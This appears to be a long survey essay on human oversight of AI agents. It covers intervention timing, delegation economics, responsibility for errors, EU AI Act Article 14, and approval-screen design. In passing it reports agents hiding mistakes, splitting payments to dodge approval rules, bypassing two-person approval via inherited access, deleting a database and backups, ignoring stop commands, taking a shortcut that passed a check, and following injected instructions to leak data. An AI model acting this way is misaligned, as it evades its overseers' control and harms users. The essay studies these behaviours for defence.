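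In Teegavarapu and colleagues' own comparison, HIL-SERL needed much more human help than Q-OIL and failed to learn some tasks in the time allowed. The training periods were short, so it might have caught up with more training.

A falling intervention rate is weak evidence for helping often early in training, because people who step in only when a robot fails will step in less as it improves. To show that early help is more useful than later help, researchers would have to give two groups of robots the same total amount of help at different times, which none of these studies did. The rate can also fall without the agent improving, if the overseer stops paying attention or the agent learns to hide its mistakes.

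All of these experiments used real or simulated robots, or toy problems. Some of the robots ran on models derived from language models, but none of the experiments tested an agent that writes code or sends email, so they don't show how strong the same effects are in such agents. The calculation of how a rescue affects an agent's reward should apply to any agent that gets credit for the final result. Safe interruptibility is less certain to carry over, because Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it extends easily to policy-search methods, which include the usual forms of reinforcement learning for language models.

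Luo and colleagues note that developers can often restore a digital system to an earlier state, whereas a robot can't undo breaking an egg. A developer who rescued a coding agent could later restore the files to their state just before the takeover and let the agent continue alone several times. If the agent recovered in most of those runs, it would deserve most of the credit for the final success, but training with the censored critic requires assuming that it would have failed.

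## Why an agent plans better when it can predict being overruled

The possibility of an override can affect an agent's work before any override happens. If someone may cancel a plan halfway, the agent has little reason to prepare for its later steps. An overseer can reduce this problem by giving the agent an area of discretion, a set of decisions it can expect to make without being overruled. This argument about planning applies to people and machines alike. Economists have also argued for discretion in companies because of its effect on motivation, but that argument may not apply to machines at all.

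### When preparation is worth its cost

Suppose the shop's agent has to change the shipping code in 30 places, and each edit is one step. It could start editing at once, or it could first write tests that make all 30 edits safer. The tests cost k to write and are worth v, but only if the overseer lets the plan run to the end. If the overseer overrules the plan at each step with probability q, it survives n steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Writing the tests therefore pays if

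v·(1 − q)ⁿ > k

The table shows what this requires at three override rates. The last column gives the longest plan in which a step whose benefit is twice the effort it takes is still worth taking.

| Chance of an override at each step (q) | Plan survives 30 steps | v must exceed | Longest plan if v = 2k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1.35k | 68 steps |
| 3% | 40% | 2.5k | 22 steps |
| 10% | 4% | 24k | 6 steps |

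An agent that expects frequent overrides should therefore work in short, separate pieces, even on a job that needs a long plan.

Only overrides that make the preparation useless count towards q. If the overseer rejects one of the 30 edits, the tests still help with the other 29. Interruptions may be rarer than the table suggests, perhaps fewer than one per 100 actions for experienced Claude Code users. But users push back far more often after a turn ends, so an agent's plans seem much more likely to change between turns than during one.

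The timing of overrides can matter as much as their number. At 3% per step, the overseer overrules the agent an average of 0.9 times in 30 steps. Suppose the overseer instead reviews the plan only after every thirtieth step and overrules it 90% of the time, which gives the same average. An agent that writes its tests straight after a review then has 30 undisturbed steps in which to use them, so they are worth writing whenever v exceeds k. If it wrote them just before a review, v would have to exceed 10k. Announced checkpoints let the agent prepare when it will have time to use the preparation, but an error made just after a review will also go unnoticed for longer.

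A rule that reserves one kind of decision, such as payments, for the overseer works similarly, because the agent can ask about those decisions before it plans around them.

### How supervision lowers initiative

The best-known economic model of this problem is in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Its "principal" and "agent" are both people, such as a manager and an employee, who are choosing a project without knowing at first what any project is worth. The manager finds out with probability E and the employee with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder.

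If the manager finds out, she picks her own favorite, whatever the employee has proposed. If she doesn't, she approves the employee's proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The employee's favorite gives him a private benefit b, such as useful experience. His own research makes a difference only if the manager hasn't found an answer herself, which has probability 1 − E. He therefore increases his effort until

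marginal cost of effort = (1 − E)·b

Closer supervision raises E, which lowers the right-hand side, so the employee puts in less effort. The manager always has formal authority, the right to decide. But the employee has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, or effective control, whenever the manager knows too little to overrule him.

An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the best project earns the manager £100, and the employee's favorite earns her £80 on average. Left entirely alone, he would find a project 90% of the time. The cost of effort rises with its square for both of them. Solving the model then gives:

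| | Manager finds the best project | Employee finds a project | Manager's average gain, after the cost of her effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workload | 22% | 70% | £61 |
| Her attention costs twice as much | 9% | 82% | £67 |
| She can never look | 0% | 90% | £72 |

The manager gains from being busier, because the employee's extra effort is worth more than the control she loses. She can't get the same benefit by promising not to intervene. Once the employee has done his research, she benefits from looking for a better option, and he knows this. Aghion and Tirole note that the employee wouldn't believe a manager who said she would play golf instead, while real overload is credible. They conclude that a firm should give its managers somewhat too many people to supervise.

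The result depends on how closely the manager's and employee's interests agree. If the employee's favorite earned the manager only £40, doubling the cost of her attention would lower her gain from about £37 to £36.

The model applies to the search for good ideas, not to rules that both sides know in advance. More checking makes people behave better when the offense is clear, such as embezzling money. Aghion and Tirole also warn that a count of overrulings misses the proposals employees no longer make because they expect a refusal. A low override rate may therefore mean that the overseer has taught people, or conceivably agents, to make only safe proposals.

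The paper describes a compromise between full control and full delegation. The employee starts work without approval. The manager can stop it later, but she loses something by doing so, which means she will overrule him only when a lot is at stake. Reviewing an agent's code after it has been written is similar, because throwing it away wastes enough work to discourage overrides on matters of taste.

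### Why a superior can't intervene only when it helps

In 1985 the economist Oliver Williamson asked why managers in companies can't intervene only when it does more good than harm. Suppose a firm buys one of its suppliers, tells both sets of managers to carry on as if they were still separate, and steps in only where there is a clear gain. The merged firm should never do worse than the two separate ones, and should usually do a little better. By that logic, one giant firm should end up running the whole economy, but this hasn't happened.

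Williamson argued that the owner can't credibly promise to refrain from intervening. *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (Foss, 2006) quotes his examples of promises that are costly to enforce after a merger, such as rewarding innovation in full and leaving promotion prospects unchanged. An independent supplier that cuts its costs keeps the savings, and a court will enforce its contract, whereas a division manager has to trust the owner not to adjust the accounts. An intervention that looks profitable at the time can therefore do harm by breaking a commitment that people had relied on.

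Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, finds that in all the main solutions economists have proposed, the principal "stays in the game" after writing the contract, and everyone plans around what the principal will want to do later. In older theories of contracts, the principal wrote the contract and then had no further role.

Good intentions don't solve this problem. In Crémer's model, an employee works hard partly to prove his ability. An owner who can observe that ability directly will forgive a bad result because she knows he was unlucky. This is fair and does him no harm, but it gives him less reason to work hard, so the owner would get more effort if she knew less about his ability.

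Foss doubts that firms are always worse than markets at keeping promises. In a country with unreliable courts, a supplier may have more reason to trust the company that owns it than its customers. Trust depends on whether something holds the stronger party to its word, and being inside a company neither guarantees that nor rules it out.

The inability to commit can also make intervention intermittent. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models a government that relies on a local authority to prevent riots or terrorism. The government can't see how hard the local authority tries, so it intervenes by force after a very large disturbance. Force hurts both sides, but the threat of it gives the local authority a reason to try.

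If the government could commit to its threats in advance, it would make the intervention permanent, since that is the strongest possible threat. But a government that can't commit will carry out a threat that also harms itself only if it expects cooperation to resume afterwards. The harsher the intervention, the sooner cooperation has to resume. Repeated, temporary interventions can therefore be the best policy available, even though some of them punish a local authority that was only unlucky. This is a weak argument for occasionally interrupting an AI agent, because the interventions work purely as punishment, and stopping one task last week won't make an agent try harder on the task it is doing now.

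### Superiors who motivate by intervening

*Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) starts from a case that doesn't fit Aghion and Tirole's model. Apple's designers often said that Steve Jobs motivated them by intervening, even though he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. He kept the best features of their designs and threw out the worst, so they could be more confident that their work would lead to a great product.

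In this model the employee looks for an idea, and the manager then tries to find out how good it is. If she learns nothing, she approves it. The employee works until

marginal cost of effort = V − E·R

where V is the average value of an idea to the employee, E is the chance that the manager learns what it is worth, and R is the average value to him of the ideas she would then reject, counting the others as zero. If she mostly rejects ideas that would have harmed him too, R is negative, and closer attention makes him work harder.

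Suppose 70% of a designer's ideas would bring her £100 and the other 30% would cost her £100 in damage to her reputation. With a manager who approves everything, an idea is worth £40 to her on average. With one who always spots and stops the bad ideas, it is worth £70. But if the manager rejects half of the good ideas to cut costs and lets the bad ones through, it is worth only £5. To work out what an idea is worth, the designer only needs to know which kind of manager she has.

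Frequent intervention can also help if people expect it. Foss's later essay, *More on Selective Intervention*, describes his study with three colleagues of 528 units of a large European financial company in 13 countries. Units were better at putting headquarters' strategy into practice if they were in functions where people saw headquarters as intervening often. Foss suggests that frequent, visible interventions make priorities clear, whereas people have to guess what rare ones mean.

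The study relied on surveys in a single company, and carrying out headquarters' strategy is not the same as showing initiative. Headquarters might also find it easier to be active in functions that already work well. Still, the result fits the planning argument that an agent can cope with many overrides if it knows roughly when and where they will come. Foss's earlier work on Oticon, a hearing-aid maker, points to the opposite case. The company gave its staff a lot of freedom, but management's interventions made that freedom hard to sustain.

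### Which arguments carry over to AI agents

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the economists' vocabulary of delegation fits AI agents well, but the assumption that agents have private interests to be aligned through incentives does not. An agent may instead have picked up tendencies that differ from what its overseer wants. So there is no obvious private benefit b, such as a promotion, and Aghion and Tirole's equation gives no direct reason to expect a closely supervised agent to try less hard. But an agent penalized in training for being overridden might learn to propose only overly cautious plans, which would have a similar effect.

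The planning inequality still holds for an agent with no interests of its own, since k and v can be the overseer's costs and benefits. Such an agent should still skip the tests if the overseer will probably cancel the plan.

Without a conflict of interest, however, a promise not to intervene is less useful than it is in a company. Suppose a preparatory step costs £20 and adds £30 to the value of finishing the job. Half the time, the overseer thinks of a different approach midway, worth £10 more than finishing an unprepared job. An overseer who knows about the preparation will keep to the plan without having promised to, since switching would gain £10 and lose £30. The agent should therefore prepare, for a net gain of £10.

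If the overseer can't see the preparation and switches whenever the new approach looks better, preparing gains nothing on average, because its £30 is lost half the time. The agent should then skip it, which leaves only the £5 average gain from the new approach. The overseer could restore the £10 by promising not to interfere, but the agent could also restore it by recording in its log what a change of plan would waste. If an agent and its overseer have the same goal, and the overseer can see what is at stake and judges it well, overriding whenever it helps is already the best policy.

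Overseers often judge badly, though, as most of the bail judges did when they overruled the risk score. If such an overseer commits to staying out of some decisions, they make fewer bad interventions, and the agent's plans also become safer.

Aghion and Tirole expect a patient manager to earn a reputation for overruling people only in important matters. An employee remembers this from one project to the next, but an agent that begins each session with no record of the last one can't, so someone has to write down the overseer's habits. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about values and priorities, which employees absorb from coworkers and can check in conversation. They propose that the overseer state rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then revise them after reviewing what it did.

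Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved each reply, the agent would save her little work. If she looked only at monthly patterns, she could miss a breach of confidentiality. Rules set in advance let the agent decline routine invitations by itself and pass sensitive letters to her. Mirsky and colleagues likewise recommend letting users limit an agent's choices without specifying every action, as some drone flight-planning systems already do.

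Writing the rules down helps only if the agent can recognize the situations they cover. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling. Its overseer lets it open only the push doors. If the robot can't tell the two kinds apart, the overseer's consistent answers will seem random to it. To be predictable, an overseer therefore has to use distinctions that the agent can detect.

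### Evidence from agents

No published experiment seems to have compared how well language-model agents plan with and without advance warning of overrides, while keeping the number of overrides the same. In InterruptBench, for example, all the interruptions came without warning. The available evidence is about related questions.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, using agents that know which actions will need approval. The system studied protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page. It labels such material as untrusted and keeps it hidden until the agent decides to read it. From then on, any consequential action needs a person's approval.

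Earlier agents didn't know these rules and often triggered approval requests they could have avoided. The new agent, Prudentia, can read the rules in its tool descriptions and has to write a plan before it opens anything untrusted. It can also ask a person to vouch for a text. If an email lists ten things to do, an agent that reads it without asking will need ten approvals, but one that first asks the person to vouch for the email will need only one.

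On a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than the earlier system. When no approvals were available, its completion rate was up to 9% higher. This is good evidence that agents can plan around a known boundary. But the option to vouch for a text was new, so knowing the rules may explain only part of the improvement. The researchers also assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful task, so the results can't show how an agent plans when it may be refused.

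Basich and colleagues included refusals and overrides in a simulation of a robot that delivers packages on a campus. The robot could leave an action to a person, ask for approval, act while a person watched, or act alone. It learned how likely the person was to approve or override each action, and chose the plan with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for using the person's help. In some cases it learned to detour via a parking lot instead of using a crosswalk with poor visibility.

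On the first run of a repeated delivery, the robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By run 150 it asked for none, doing 87.5% of its actions alone and leaving the rest to the person. The expected cost of a delivery rose at first and then fell steadily. Basich and colleagues attribute the fall both to better predictions and to the wider permissions the robot gained, so the fall doesn't measure the value of prediction alone. The method assumes that the person answers consistently and that their standards eventually stop changing, so a tired or moody overseer would be harder to learn from.

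Other studies look at how language models behave when they expect to run out of resources, which, like an override, ends their work early. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that agents that could see how many tool calls they had left adapted their plans and got better results for the same cost. This supports the idea that knowing about a limit helps an agent plan.

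Agents don't always use such information well. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five leading agents could predict how much more of their budget a task would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this. An agent that misjudges how long its plan will take can't fit the plan between two checkpoints, even if it knows when they are.

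Models can also make the opposite mistake of expecting a limit that they won't reach. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they might run out of room, although they had enough. Among attempts by the same model at the same difficulty, those that expressed this concern were 15.3 percentage points less likely to succeed, and when they did succeed, their answers were 54% longer. The concern may partly result from an attempt already going badly. But training a model on examples without it made it less common and improved performance on some puzzles, which suggests that it does some harm.

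Anthropic saw similar behavior in long coding jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to expect its memory to fill up, but Opus 4.5 largely did not. An overseer who tells an agent "I may stop you at any time" could conceivably make some models rush in the same way. A specific statement, such as "I will review the plan after the database is finished", seems less likely to do so.

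In the same project, Anthropic had one agent write software and another test it. Before each stage, the two agreed on what would count as finished, in one case listing 27 criteria. The coding agent then had limited discretion in how to meet those criteria, knowing its work would be checked at the end of the stage. This setup produced a working game where a single agent had produced a broken one, though it cost over 20 times as much and differed in several other ways. With the later Opus 4.6, the developer removed the stages and tested the work only at the end, so stronger agents may need fewer agreed checkpoints.

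Predictable oversight is riskier than unpredictable oversight in one way, because an agent that knows which actions require human review can choose actions that avoid it. Prudentia does this by design, which is safe because the system blocks any action that breaks the rules, whatever the agent's plan. A looser rule, such as asking before any payment over £500, might lead an agent to split a £600 payment into two of £300.

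An overseer can guard against this by keeping overrides predictable and inspecting a random sample of the agent's finished work, which doesn't disrupt any plan in progress. If the sample includes split payments, the overseer can change the rule before the next job. The overseer can save sudden interventions for harm that must be stopped immediately.

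## Who is responsible when control is shared

Overruling an agent partway through a task makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result. Suppose a shop's agent drafts an email about a sale, a developer changes one line and approves it, and four thousand customers receive the wrong price. The agent may have misread the price list, or the developer's edit may have introduced the mistake. The developer may also have missed the agent's mistake because the shop's owner wanted forty such emails checked within the hour.

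### Four meanings of responsibility

The simplest meaning of responsibility is causal. Something contributed to the wrong email if, without it, the email would have been different or less likely to go out. By this test the agent, the developer and the owner may all have contributed, and their shares needn't add up to 100%. Anyone who approves or overrides an action also becomes one of the causes, whether or not they understood what was happening.

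Moral blame requires more than helping to cause an error. According to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have a suitable alternative to choose. If an agent writes an email with the wrong price and a developer approves it without any way to see the correct one, the developer has helped to cause the error but doesn't deserve much blame for it.

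Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some kinds of legal liability, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The shop might therefore have to compensate its customers even if nobody there did anything blameworthy.

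People can also hold the agent itself responsible, in a limited, practical sense. A company can take away an agent's permission to send emails after a run of bad ones and give it back after a run of good ones. The company is using past decisions to predict future ones, so it needs to know which past decisions were the agent's. This doesn't assume that the agent feels guilt or deserves punishment.

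### Why overrides spoil an agent's record

Suppose one agent gets 10% of its emails wrong, but a reviewer stops nine in ten of the bad ones, so only about 1% of the emails sent are wrong. A second agent gets 2% wrong and nobody reviews its work. A company that looked only at the emails sent would trust the first agent more. If it then removed the reviewer, that agent would send customers about ten times as many wrong emails.

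The company can avoid this mistake by scoring each proposal as it stood before anyone changed it. This works well for single emails, but less well for long jobs, where later steps build on whatever the overseer changed. If the overseer overrides each step with probability q, the average number of decisions that the agent makes in an n-step job before anyone has changed its course is

(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / q

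In a 30-step job, that comes to about 26 decisions if q is 1%, 20 if it is 3%, and fewer than 10 if it is 10%. At 10%, a company could see how the agent performs from start to finish without an override in only about four jobs in 100, and those would probably be the easy ones. Giving the agent an area of discretion produces a much clearer record, but a company can safely do so only where mistakes do little damage.

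The record also has to separate the agent's decisions from those of the person whose account it uses. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug in December 2025. Changes to the live system normally needed two people's approval, but the inherited access let the agent bypass this rule. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. If an agent had its own account and permissions, its decisions would be easier to trace, and the company could revoke its access without locking out the engineer.

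A bad record isn't always the model's fault, either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* draws on 695 reported incidents to argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how it is set up, and that whoever chose the settings is partly responsible. If the shop's agent sent bad emails because its price list was outdated, restricting its permissions wouldn't fix the cause.

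### Gaps in responsibility and misplaced blame

Matthias argues that machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. With an ordinary product, the user learns from the instructions what it will do, and so has control over it and is responsible for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes in normal use, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

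A machine that learns while it operates fits neither case. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale, and neither could the building's owner. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap, and concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find new ways of dealing with the harm they do.

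Many of today's agents don't retrain themselves as they work, but Matthias's argument requires only that they be unpredictable, and nobody can predict everything an agent will do in 200 actions. The argument is less convincing when people knowingly take a risk. Matthias says that a statistical fact, such as how many elevators perform well, doesn't help settle who is responsible for a particular failure. But a shop that knows one email in a hundred will be wrong, and sends them all unchecked, can't reasonably claim to be surprised by an error, and it can be responsible for accepting the risk even if it didn't foresee that particular error.

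Matthias also dismisses having an expert check everything the machine produces, because he thinks nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. This is wrong for many agents, because a developer can often review a repair much faster than they could write it. His other doubts about supervision are stronger. People can't supervise a machine that knows more than they do about the situation or acts too fast for them to follow.

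Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what kind of control would close the gap. Their paper comes out of the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" without defining it. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behavior must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
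- **Tracing:** at least one person who helped design or use the system must be able to understand what it can do, and must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if things were different. The paper's example is a program that distinguished photos of wolves from photos of huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow "wolf". Likewise, an agent that stops before every large payment may seem to respond to the risk of fraud but actually respond only to the size of the payment.

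Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. Suppose the engineers who built the shop's agent know that it sometimes confuses currencies, but expect customers to check for this. The clerk who checks the emails knows she will be blamed for mistakes, but believes the agent is reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a gap remains unless the same person both understands the agent and feels responsible for its mistakes.

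*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different failure, in which people find someone to blame but choose the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. *Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column about her work, applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car.

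Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same accident, because Matthias asks whom people can fairly blame and Elish asks whom they blame in practice. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it can show that misplaced blame happens but not how often. The nearest person is sometimes at fault, since some operators have the information and time they need and still don't use them.

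### Three overseers and one bad email

How much these arguments depend on the frequency of intervention becomes clearer if the same wrong email goes out under three different overseers.

The first is a clerk who approves every email. She helped cause the error, since refusing would have prevented it. Whether she deserves blame under Matthias's conditions depends on what she could see. If the screen showed the email beside the current price list, she had the facts she needed and could have refused. If it showed only "Send campaign 14?", she could still have refused, but she lacked those facts.

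The tracking condition applies to the agent and the clerk together, and they meet it only if they would reliably stop an email with a wrong price. Suppose the clerk catches only 5% of bad emails, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system is perfectly reliable, but 5% would fail any sensible threshold. They also say that being in the loop is not enough for control, particularly if the job amounts to pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

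Elish's warning fits the clerk best, because the clerk's approval is on file. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the dangerous commands went through with a person's approval. If those commands had been real, an investigator would have found that a person consented to each one. Frequent approval can therefore produce a long record of consent even when people have very little control.

The second overseer is a developer who watches the agent and rarely steps in. By Matthias's standard, this developer isn't to blame for failing to prevent something that happened too fast to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It also describes a user who saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and had deleted more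 than 200 by then.

Tracing bases responsibility on earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a developer who lets an agent email every customer without approval is responsible for that choice, if they understood what the agent might do. This condition matters in the nine-second deletion, because the agent used an access key that had been issued for managing internet domains, with no warning that it could also delete the database. Some of the responsibility then belongs to whoever designed the key.

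Someone who rarely intervenes can also be blamed in hindsight. If the developer stopped two bad emails last month but lets one through now, people will ask why, even if nothing about it looked unusual. The Uber safety driver had a similar duty to step in at any moment, even during long stretches when the car needed no help.

The third overseer is a manager who only sets rules. Matthias's responsibility gap looks widest here, because the manager is furthest from the individual email and least able to foresee it. But by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, this manager may have the most control of the three. Suppose a rule holds back any email whose prices don't match the official list, and the manager has tested it and accepts responsibility for it. The system then always responds to whether the prices match, which is the relevant fact, and the manager can answer for how it works.

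Scholars disagree in the same way about weapons. Some insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper planning beforehand is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that following an official procedure is sufficient, because a commander may follow it without being able to judge what the weapon will do. A manager who copies the rules from a template without knowing how the agent behaves would lack adequate control for the same reason.

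If Elish is right, the manager is probably also the least likely of the three to be blamed, since the accident happens far from their desk. A clerk who was on duty that day may well get the blame, even if the fault was in the rules.

### Overseers without the means to oversee

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to AI agents. They argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, for example, it assured users, "you're always in control". Passi and Singh warn that users may become "liability sponges", who take on responsibility for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

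They say that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge** means understanding what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and which parts of the work need attention.
- **Observation** means being able to see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
- **Control** means being able to direct its work, for instance by limiting its access to data or forbidding certain actions.
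- **Intervention** means stepping in to pause, redirect or reverse the work before errors build up.

Intervention depends on the other three, but in the agents that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. Passi and Singh suggest this is partly because adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. More prompts give users more chances to intervene and more responsibility, but don't make them better at judging when to intervene.

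Their main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages. Instead it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

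A user with an excellent stop button would have had no reason to press it. Reading every step isn't a practical answer either. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were furthest apart from west to east. To check how they reached the answer, a user would have had to read 90 messages totaling 7,230 words.

The laboratory evidence shows how hard supervision is, even for experts who examine finished work without the pressure of a live system. It is weaker on blame, because the cases are tests of agents in which nobody suffered a serious loss and no user was held liable for one. The claim that users will be blamed is based mostly on Elish's work and on how companies describe their products.

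Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that led to it. They also want organizations that use agents to decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records or make it repeat work, and to give those people the time and training to do so. This would also make blame fairer, since someone who had the time, information and authority to stop an error has much less excuse for letting it through.

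### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems (the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026). These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system), or both.

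The system must allow the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

These points largely overlap with Passi and Singh's four components. None of them sets a frequency for intervention. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a system, but an overseer who never does so doesn't break the rule for that reason alone. The closest thing to a required frequency applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

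Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. The shop's coding agent would probably fall outside both groups. An agent that sorted job applications for the shop would probably be high-risk, but other cases are less clear. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

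Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the rule suits agents even where it applies. The rule assumes that an overseer can understand what the system is doing as it happens, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically possible. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one after an agent has emailed every applicant.

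They also find a weakness in how the Act divides responsibility for oversight. Providers must design for oversight, but deployers have limited duties. They must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system as the instructions describe, and suspend it if serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as not requiring deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. That reading is open to some dispute, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and a regulator might decide that these include the oversight measures. If the reading is right, though, the Act requires the least of the deployer, even though the deployer decides how many approvals a clerk must handle in an hour.

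The duty concerning automation bias raises a similar problem. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether making people aware of the bias is enough, since a system's design and the conditions of its use can also cause it. The aviation experiments support this doubt, because teaching people about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. A provider could meet a narrow reading of the duty by putting a warning on the approval screen, which would make it harder for the clerk to argue that she had not been warned.

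Complying with Article 14 wouldn't settle who pays for the harm, either. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

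## Choosing which actions reach a person

An overseer can pay proper attention to only a small part of what an agent does, so a lot depends on which part that is. In Turan's simulation, asking about fewer actions made the system safer only if the guard could pick out the risky ones. Designers have five main ways of choosing:

| Method | An action reaches a person when |
|---|---|
| Sorting by consequence | it could do serious harm that nobody can undo |
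| Standing rules | someone has marked that kind of action "ask" |
| Automated review | a second model objects to it |
| Requests from the agent | the agent decides that it needs help or permission |
| Graduated autonomy | the agent hasn't yet earned the right to do that kind of work alone |

Products often combine several of these.

### Severity and reversibility

The value of checking an action beforehand depends on how much harm would remain if someone caught and repaired the mistake later. If the shop's agent deletes the product database, an hour-old backup limits the loss to the last hour's changes. The loss L in the single-action inequality may therefore be larger for a wrong price emailed to customers than for the deletion, even though the deletion looks more serious.

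*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends giving agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and adjusting their permissions to the risk in fields such as healthcare.

Sorting actions this way requires knowing what each one will do, which is hard to tell from the tool's name. For example, uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak, so Anthropic's automated reviewer checks the destination first.

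Models can do the sorting, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 read descriptions of 120 tools and label what each could do, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan used these labels to simulate a ban on each kind of action, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through, and 4% of the tools that should have been allowed were blocked. Sending the least certain cases to a person reduced the share that wrongly got through only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so error rates on ordinary ones are probably lower.

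### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Even perfect labels for single actions can miss a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's restriction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

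Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases. A separate program records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the program records that the file was derived from everything the agent read to make it. The screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a sentence relating the action to the restriction: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events that support this sentence, and has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

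Eighty unpaid volunteers tested this screen and three simpler ones, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe:

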